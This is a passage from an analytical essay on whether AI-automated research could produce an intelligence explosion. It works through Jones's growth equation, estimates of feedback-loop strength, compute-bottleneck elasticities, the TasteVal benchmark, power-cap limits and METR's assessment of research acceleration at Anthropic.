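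Real ceilings may also move while the loop is running. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements to training help mainly large models, so developers who keep adding computing power gain far more from new algorithms than those who stay small. More chips could then raise the ceiling for software, and a shortage could hold it down. A steadily rising ceiling would keep the loop amplifying for longer than in any of Burtsev's scenarios with a fixed ceiling.

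*From AGI to ASI* suggests looking for scaling laws of recursive improvement, which would let researchers predict from early data where a trend will level off. Such laws would be useful within a paradigm, but researchers can't use data from one paradigm to predict how much improvement the next will allow.

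## Whether AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it

Burtsev chose his hardening exponent himself, but economists have tried to measure whether researchers improve faster than research gets harder. They start from Charles Jones's 1995 equation for technological progress in whole economies.

### Jones's equation with AI researchers

In Ord's notation, the equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

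A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. It is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, a team four times as large makes progress only twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

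Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves each time technology improves fourfold. A fixed number of researchers therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially because better technology allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

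AI could supply them much faster. Suppose AI systems do all the research and A is their computational efficiency. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many systems, so L = CA, where C is the available computing power. Jones's equation then becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, this is the growth equation again, with the returns exponent r equal to 1 + λ − β. Growth explodes if λ is greater than β and fizzles out if λ is smaller.

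For example, let λ be 0.8 and β be 0.5. When A doubles, the extra labour makes research 1.74 times as fast, but new ideas become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 1.41. The growth rate therefore rises by 23 percent, so the next doubling takes 19 percent less time. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about four years and eight months, and infinitely many take about five years and four months.

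If we swap the two values, so that λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the one before, and ten doublings take about 30 years. AI does all the research in both cases.

The model covers only running more copies of the same researcher. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and the best strategy would presumably do both.

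### One letter for two numbers

Some papers use r for the ratio λ/β, which Cunningham and colleagues call the *return to research*, instead of the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both are above 1 when λ is greater than β, so they give the same threshold, but their values differ. In the explosive example above, the exponent is 1.3 and the return to research is 1.6. In the other example, they are 0.7 and 0.625.

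Confusing them can make an explosion look much faster than it is. If someone put 1.6 into the growth equation as the exponent, infinitely many doublings would seem to fit into less than three years, when the correct figure is more than five. To convert one number into the other, we also need to know β:

exponent = 1 + β × (return to research − 1)

If β is only 0.1, a return of 1.6 gives an exponent of 1.06, which is barely explosive. The available data mostly provide estimates of the ratio, so they can indicate which side of the threshold we are on, but not how quickly growth would speed up or slow down.

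### How fast software has improved

The return to research can be estimated from just two growth rates. For technology to grow at a steady rate, the benefit of extra researchers has to cancel the rising difficulty exactly. This happens when

return to research = growth rate of A / growth rate of research effort

If efficiency doubles twice in the time that research effort doubles once, the return is 2.

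In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this approach to ask what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. They collected estimates of how fast software has reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance:

| Type of system | Time for efficiency to double |
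|---|---|
| Image recognition, training, 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Image recognition, use, 2012–2017 | 15 months |
| Translation, training | 4 to 6 months |
| The board game Go, training | 4 months |
| The video game Dota, training | 25 days |
| Language models, training, 2012–2023 | 8 months (range 5 to 14) |
| Language models, cost of use, since late 2021 | 3.6 months |

Eth and Davidson gave most weight to language models and settled on about six months. They thought eight months was too slow because that figure leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting, and 3.6 months was too fast because that figure includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

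If software efficiency doubles every six months, the return to research is 2 when the number of researchers doubles each year and 1.26 when it triples. Eth and Davidson concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put the return above 1. But for language models alone, the uncertainty about the doubling time is wide enough that the return could be above or below 1. If the number of researchers doubles each year, a doubling time of 5 months gives a return of 2.4, while 14 months gives 0.86.

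Their measure of research effort is also debatable, because it counts only people. AI researchers have had rapidly growing numbers of chips to experiment with, and some of the progress the calculation credits to people may be due to the chips. Cunningham and colleagues count both, averaging the growth of each input weighted by its share of spending. They cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grow two- to threefold a year and that the total stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold. If chips count as research effort, effort has grown faster and the return to research is lower.

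Forethought cites an analysis of many families of algorithms, not just those used in AI. On very large problems, about a quarter of the families doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average, but close to half barely improved over several decades. If a new AI paradigm relied on algorithms that improve that slowly, returns measured on language models would be a poor guide to it.

### Measuring today's loop

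Eth and Davidson's question is about a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three factors:

return to research × research gained from ability × ability gained from efficiency > 1

The second factor is the percentage rise in effective research effort when AI ability rises by one percent. The third is the percentage rise in ability when algorithms become one percent more efficient. We call the product the *loop strength*. In Jones's equation with AI researchers, a one percent rise in efficiency adds one percent to research labour, so the last two factors multiply to 1 and the condition reduces to λ > β.

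Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because they estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and treat each point as a fixed percentage rise in ability. Using 2.7 times as much computing power in training raises ECI by about 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power. The loop would therefore sustain itself if each ECI point raised research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

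The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which gives an estimated loop strength of about 0.56.

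Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. An engineer's productivity also overstates the effect on research, because research depends on computing power as well as labour. Correcting for either problem would weaken the loop. Two of the paper's authors describe the calibration in their note for METR as "very loose" and a first draft.

The result is also sensitive to how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of this growth rate. The table shows the loop strength each estimate implies if research effort triples every year and the other values stay the same. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

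| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining of small models) | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining of the largest models) | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold (pretraining, the value used above) | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold (all of AI development) | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold (all of AI development) | 2.10 | 1.18 |

The last estimate would put today's loop above the threshold, but it fits badly with the rest of the calibration. A tenfold rise in efficiency would add 15 ECI points a year, and the growth in training compute, at least fourfold a year, would add at least 9 more, for a total of at least 24. Anthropic's models gained only 16 points in more than a year. A threefold rise in efficiency, with the same growth in training compute, predicts about 16 points a year, which is much closer.

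A more serious problem is that 9 percent is an average over 16 points, while the condition depends on what the next point would add. Suppose AI doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be 9 percent, but each of the last four points would have added about 19 percent, and the loop strength would have reached 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their calibration is therefore reasonable evidence that the loop was too weak on average from early 2025 to mid-2026, but weaker evidence that it is still too weak now.

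### Naam's case for a much weaker loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) puts the loop further from the threshold. Using the model by Cunningham and colleagues, he concludes that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away". He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology. He also says he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data could change his conclusion.

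A gap of five to ten times means a loop strength between 0.1 and 0.2. If we keep Cunningham and colleagues' other values, AI would have made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 ECI points, instead of four times. That range isn't implausible, since technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and self-reports may well be too high. The difference between 0.56 and Naam's range could therefore depend on how much one trusts engineers' estimates of their own productivity.

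According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), Naam's main reasons for expecting a weak loop are that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the last, that progress needs exponentially more resources, and that nobody has yet seen progress accelerate.

The argument about resources is less damaging than it sounds. In Jones's equation, steady exponential progress requires exponentially growing research effort whenever ideas get harder to find, on both sides of the threshold. Doubling technology every year requires effort to grow by 54 percent a year in the explosive example and to triple every year in the other. Budgets grow exponentially in both cases, so what matters is how fast effort has to grow compared with technology.

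Whether returns appear to diminish can also depend on a chart's axes. ECI, like a chess rating, turns exponential growth into a straight line, so its curve flattens when plotted against dollars spent, even if the loop is strong enough to produce explosive growth. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop's strength doesn't depend on the scale. If ECI points were half as large, each would add half as much to research, but a given rise in efficiency would bring twice as many points. We therefore can't determine the loop's strength from a chart that shows only one of these factors.

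The short tasks are better evidence, though they also need careful reading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts of how long a task AI can complete with data from inside two companies. At an 80 percent success rate, extrapolations from ECI predicted tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI had measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google had. A constant ratio between forecast and measurement would not weaken the loop, because both would grow at the same percentage rate and the second factor depends on how much research improves when ability rises. Naam's more important finding is that the gap widened. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations had predicted.

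His claim that progress hasn't accelerated is now in dispute. Smith cites a METR assessment from November that finds an acceleration at Anthropic and attributes most of it to AI. He also reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that progress has sped up, though they share Naam's doubts about an explosion. They base their doubts on the rising cost of each unit of progress, from which they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Like Thorstad's argument about harder ideas, this doesn't rule out an explosion, because λ could still be larger than β.

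Naam argues that diminishing returns would remain even if AI did all the research. He is right that automation doesn't make ideas easier to find, but it could still make the loop much stronger. Today, a more efficient model adds only a little to a research effort that still depends on people. With full automation, the same gain would increase the entire research workforce proportionally. In the simple model with AI researchers, the loop strength would rise to the return to research itself, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 1, right at the threshold. So measuring today's loop can't show that a fully automated one would be too weak. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith cites on the other side, expects such a change to come suddenly. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from poor to superhuman within a few years.

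A better argument against a fully automated explosion is that λ may be low. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026), argues that running many agents in parallel helps them solve problems faster but does little to help them solve harder ones, and that the gains may stop altogether. If λ were 0.2, a hundred times as many agents would make research only 2.5 times as fast, and growth would fizzle out unless β were smaller still. Naam acknowledges that he has less experimental data on this than he would like. The argument also applies mainly to extra copies of the same model. If AI research produced better researchers and not just more of them, as Ord expects, a low λ would be less of an obstacle.

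### Fast progress below the threshold

In his introduction to Naam's post, Smith says he is agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion will happen but expects the AI of 2040 to "look godlike" either way. The equations give some support to the idea that the threshold matters less than its prominence in the debate suggests.

A loop with a strength below 1 can't keep progress accelerating by itself, but it still multiplies the effect of outside inputs. If the loop strength is 0.5, each trip around the loop adds half as much as the one before, so the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or twice the original effect. In general, the loop multiplies the long-run growth rate by 1/(1 − loop strength).

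The table applies this to a case where algorithms would triple in efficiency every year without help from AI. It leaves out the further boost from growing training compute.

| Loop strength | Multiplier on the growth rate | Eventual yearly growth in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3-fold |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 3.4-fold |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 3.9-fold |
| 0.56 | 2.3 | 12-fold |
| 0.9 | 10 | 59,000-fold |

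AI's help makes little difference to the growth rate on Naam's estimate, but more than doubles it on the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. Both estimates put the loop currently below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. These growth rates require the number of people and the amount of computing power to keep growing at their old pace. In the last row, efficiency would probably run into some other limit within a year.

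A software loop that is too weak by itself could be part of a larger loop that is strong enough. Better AI earns money, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) derived the general condition for several such loops running together. In the simplest version, the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops must sum to more than 1. If software contributes 0.56, the economic loops must contribute more than 0.44. Spending on training compute could contribute that much alone if each ECI point raised a company's budget by about 7 percent and its computing power grew in proportion. Cunningham and colleagues expect loops of this kind to be slower because they require building chips and data centres.

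AI could also bring a large one-time gain when it takes over the research. If AI supplied a hundred times as much research labour as people did, and λ were 0.5, research would become ten times as fast. Forethought considers a labour increase of this size realistic, because companies could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. The next table shows how many times efficiency would double after the speed-up for different values of the returns exponent, assuming that the speed-up happens overnight, that efficiency had been doubling every six months, and that computing power then stays fixed.

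| Returns exponent | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Back to the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 | after 16 months |
| 0.7 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 10.7 | after 26 months |
| 1 | 5.0 | 20 | 40 | never |
| 1.2 | 8.5 | infinite after 4.3 months | | |

People would have doubled efficiency twice in the first year. With an exponent of 0.7, well below the threshold, AI doubles it almost eight times, which is nearly four years of software progress at the human pace. If software has accounted for half of all AI progress, this equals about two years of overall progress, even without any new chips. Progress slows from the first day and eventually falls below the human pace, but by then efficiency has risen about 2,000-fold.

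The example depends heavily on the initial speed-up. To fit three years of overall progress into the first year without new chips, software has to make six years of progress. With an exponent of 1, research would have to start six times as fast as before. With an exponent of 0.7, it would have to start 27 times as fast, which takes about 700 times as much labour if λ is 0.5. A delay between finding an improvement and using it would reduce the gains further.

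In 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated this kind of transition many times with different assumptions, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They also held computing power constant. Their results give the probability of a large amount of overall progress in a short time:

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
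| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Davidson and Houlden warn against trusting the exact numbers, which depend on a fair amount of guesswork. Their simulations put a ceiling on software efficiency, so they do not assume that software can improve forever. The ceiling is somewhere between 6 and 16 tenfold improvements above the level at which AI takes over the research. At the recent rate of about one tenfold improvement a year, this is 6 to 16 years of progress. A ceiling below ten tenfold improvements rules out ten years of progress, which helps explain the smaller probabilities in the second row. Three years of progress takes only three tenfold improvements, so even the lowest ceiling they considered leaves enough room for it.

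## Whether computing power and experiments cap the loop

AI research requires experiments as well as thinking, but the simplest version of Jones's equation includes only the thinking. Researchers have to train trial models to find out whether their ideas work, and a trial that occupies a chip for a week takes a week however fast the researcher thinks. If AI supplied a million times as much thinking and nobody added chips, most of the new researchers might just wait for a chip to become free. Critics of a software-only intelligence explosion call this limit the *compute bottleneck*.

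### How far labour can replace chips

Economists often describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is research effort, K is research compute and L is labour, including the work of AI systems. All three start at 1. The exponent ρ (rho) determines the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

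If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 2/(1/K + 1/L). With K fixed at 1, adding labour shrinks 1/L towards zero and Y approaches 2. Unlimited AI labour could therefore at most double research effort. If σ is above 1, research effort has no such cap. The table shows research effort for different amounts of labour when compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | A million times | Unlimited |
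|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | no cap |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | about 250,000 | no cap |

The cap also depends on the weights. With σ at 0.5, lowering compute's weight to a quarter would raise the cap from 2 to 4.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for the loop when compute is fixed. If σ is above 1, growth still explodes when λ (the gain from adding researchers) is greater than β (how quickly ideas get harder to find). If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, λ/2 has to be greater than β. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, growth would then fizzle out, though it would explode if only labour mattered. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if ideas get *easier* to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible,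 because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

An elasticity below 1 caps the speed of research but not the level that ability can reach. Suppose algorithmic efficiency has been doubling every six months, β is 0.5 and λ is 1, and then unlimited AI labour arrives overnight while the number of chips stops growing. With a cap of 2, efficiency rises 5.7-fold in the first year, compared with fourfold on the old trend, but falls behind that trend after about 22 months. With a cap of 32, it rises about 540-fold in the first year, which would have taken four and a half years at the old pace, and stays ahead for more than seven years. In both cases efficiency keeps rising without limit, though by a smaller percentage each year. A bottleneck alone therefore does not rule out a dangerous burst of progress, because the height of the cap also matters.

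### Two estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies' purchases changed with prices. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. When the relative price of compute halves, a company will more than double its compute per employee if σ is above 1, so compute takes a larger share of its spending, while that share falls if σ is below 1.

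The first version of the equation put the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at 2.58. At that value, halving the relative price of compute would raise compute per employee about sixfold, and labour could replace compute well enough to keep compute from capping the loop.

The second version counts experiments close in size to a company's largest models, because a result from a tiny model may not hold for a big one. As the largest models grew, the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not use labour instead. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

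The two versions therefore lead to opposite conclusions from the same purchases. Whitfill and Wu had somewhat better data for the first version. But adding the size of training runs to the equation changed the estimate drastically, which should not have happened if the first version were correct.

The data are too limited to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost a third as much as its training compute, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Using a fixed ratio is especially damaging to the second version, because it assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The equation is also supposed to explain research compute partly by training compute, but the ratio already makes one a fixed fraction of the other.

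The ratio is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter little if the ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The staff numbers also include people who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources.

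Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the paper with Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies could give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Cheaper experiments

Because there is no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, critics have borrowed one from elsewhere. The research group Epoch AI used a figure of about 0.7 from US manufacturing, which implies a cap of roughly 6. Estimates from other industries imply caps between about 2 and 100. Tom Davidson objects to such borrowing in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argues that the estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour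 to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and think faster.

Davidson also replies that although research needs experiments, better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment takes. Suppose a doubling of efficiency halves the computing power needed for both an experiment and an AI researcher's work. A company with a fixed number of chips can then double both inputs, so research effort doubles whatever the elasticity between them. The condition for an explosion is again that λ is greater than β, as it was without the bottleneck.

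However, the computing power needed for each experiment might fall more slowly than the computing power needed for AI labour. If the number of possible experiments rises only as efficiency to the power s, with s below 1, and σ is also below 1, then an explosion requires sλ to be greater than β. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, an explosion would still be possible, but only if s were above 0.625.

A critic can answer that progress depends on experiments near the size of the largest models, which won't take less compute if those models keep growing. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer such experiments, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that researchers can learn a lot from smaller experiments. But total compute and the number of researchers both grew quickly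 during that decade, so the record doesn't show that progress could continue with a fixed number of chips.

Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts the cap at 32 or higher. In the table, 100 times as much labour produces 6 times the research effort at an elasticity of 0.83, versus 10 times at an elasticity of 1, so the bottleneck would matter fairly little at first. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. He calls this estimate very tentative, and it rests partly on his judgement that lower caps are implausible.

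The time needed to train each new model is a separate obstacle. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that better algorithms could shorten both training runs and experiments. That would speed up the loop, but any minimum training time would still rule out a finite-time singularity.

### Better choice of experiments

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs less compute to reach the same result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight AI research tasks, including selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The AI system under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second system, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task,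 and the best human attempt on each task was the baseline.

Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of leading models doubled about every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since then.

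In the production function, this skill acts like extra compute. When σ is 0.5, multiplying useful compute by 2.3 raises the cap from 2 to 4.6. Better judgement can therefore raise the cap, which more copies of the same researcher cannot do. The saving is in time, since each attempt ran its experiments one after another on the same chip, so the result bears directly on the objection that experiments are slow. The saving might be different for a company running thousands of experiments in parallel.

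Measured against the experts' final results, the models' scores doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. The two measures can differ because gains usually shrink towards the end of an attempt, so a model that finishes slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. The recent acceleration in the other measure is better evidence that AI can save compute than that it can reach results beyond human experts.

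TasteVal also leaves out much of what makes research difficult. People chose the problems, a fast and reliable score showed whether an idea had worked, and no experiment needed more than one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline to 0.54 times. The experts had not attempted this harder version, and with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Unlike the strongest human researchers, another model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was just luck.

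None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. Neither did any of the experts' submissions, so this doesn't show that AI is less inventive than people on such tasks. But progress in AI may depend on occasional new ideas, and the test provides little evidence about whether AI can supply them.

Choosing a worthwhile problem is harder to test. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer to testing this, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's preferred answers 77 percent of the time, so even experienced people often disagree about which research is worth doing.

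Thinking can also replace an experiment when a researcher can predict the result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main test. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the estimated limit that random variation puts on accuracy. On the current trend, models would close 90 percent of that gap by October 2030. The tasks were familiar and earlier results were available, so predictions about a new paradigm could be much worse.

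Jaffe and Sherburn also added their result to the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which had put the present loop below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If AI directed all experiments, no research money went to people and the recent trend continued, the loop would be self-sustaining for most of the parameter values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If people still received a third of the spending, the loop would be self-sustaining only for the higher values, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent. The calculation assumes that judgement improves as quickly in large-scale research as it did on TasteVal. It makes a fully automated explosion more plausible, but it doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold.

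### More chips and more power

Companies also keep buying chips, so a cap calculated with fixed compute will rise. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's ranking of data centres by power capacity put Colossus 2, the largest operating in September 2026, at an estimated 946 megawatts.

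If AI labour is plentiful but can't replace compute, research effort grows only as fast as compute. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year and a return to research of 1, algorithmic efficiency would eventually also grow 2.5-fold a year. This is slightly slower than the threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues use for recent years. A bottleneck this severe would prevent an explosion, but progress would continue at a pace set largely by chip production.

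New chips also need buildings and electricity. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI might speed up construction and chip-making too, but that larger loop would depend on factories and power stations, which take longer to change than software.

A shortage of chips could also cap ability. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A reaches T, better algorithms add nothing, and ability stays at T² until the company gets more chips. Evidence that many algorithmic improvements work best in large models makes such a limit plausible. But developers may have found those improvements because they were building ever larger models, and they might look for different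 ones if their compute were fixed.

### When a power limit rules out a singularity

The November 2025 framework by Jafari and colleagues gives conditions under which physical limits would rule out a finite-time singularity. They write the fastest possible improvement as

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t)

Here I is ability, and φ(t) is the most processing that the available facilities can devote to improvement at time t. Electrical power, cooling, memory bandwidth and data connections all limit φ(t), and the tightest of these limits decides its value. Φ(I) describes how much more improvement the same processing brings as the system becomes more able. A finite-time singularity is impossible if both of these conditions hold:

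1. The total processing available over any finite period is finite.
2. The integral of 1/Φ(I), from the starting level to infinity, is infinite.

A cap on power is enough for the first condition. The laws of physics require at least about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules to erase a bit of information at room temperature, so a facility using 946 megawatts could erase an enormous but finite number of bits, at most about 3 × 10^29 a second.

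The second condition is the Osgood condition, a standard one for differential equations. Ord's test for continuous growth uses the same kind of integral. The condition holds if Φ rises in proportion to ability or more slowly, but fails if Φ rises as the square of ability. In the latter case, ability could reach infinity at a finite date even though the facility uses no more power than before.

Jafari and colleagues present power caps as a practical safety measure, but by their own theorem a cap alone doesn't rule out a singularity. Someone also has to show that better systems don't get disproportionately more improvement out of each operation. The researchers propose estimating this from records of power use and benchmark scores, but those records can't settle a condition that must hold at every higher level of ability.

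Even when both conditions hold, the theorem doesn't keep the speed of growth or the final level of ability reassuringly low. With Φ(I) = I and constant power, ability could still grow exponentially, at a rate the theorem doesn't determine.

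## What measurements of AI-assisted research at the laboratories show

The dispute over bottlenecks would be easier to settle if outsiders knew how much AI already speeds up the research that produces the next model. AI companies hold most of the relevant data, and until recently they published little beyond staff surveys and counts of code. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's surveys and found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse to provide much evidence. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". In November, METR published a much more detailed study of Anthropic.

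### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The team held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, which METR did not try itself. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

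METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Calculating the strength of Anthropic's loop would require these figures. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

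### How much faster

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. A figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team.

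The public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI benchmark index. The table gives METR's estimates and two related figures. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes the 1.7 from an earlier Anthropic document on one of the company's models. METR calculated the 1.97 from an indicator in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report.

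| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| Indicator in the private risk report | 1.97 |

The interval in the first row understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of models. The range in the second row comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, and METR said most of these fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The index alone is therefore fairly weak support for a doubling, and METR's confidence depends partly on evidence that outsiders cannot check.

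METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including those developers makes the comparison misleading. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the change.

A single unusually good model can look like the start of a faster trend. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Newer internal models continue the steeper trend, which makes that reading less likely and is a good reason to take the acceleration seriously. Outsiders who follow only product launches may therefore notice a change late.

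Progress can also speed up without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability in April 2026 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, apparently because of reasoning models, which use a method developed by people to work through a problem before answering. In a September data insight, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) then reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 that month, up from the previous high of 169. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly tied it. The five-point gain equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate. Like METR's figure of 1.4, the index suggests that the industry has sped up but doesn't show why.

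### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

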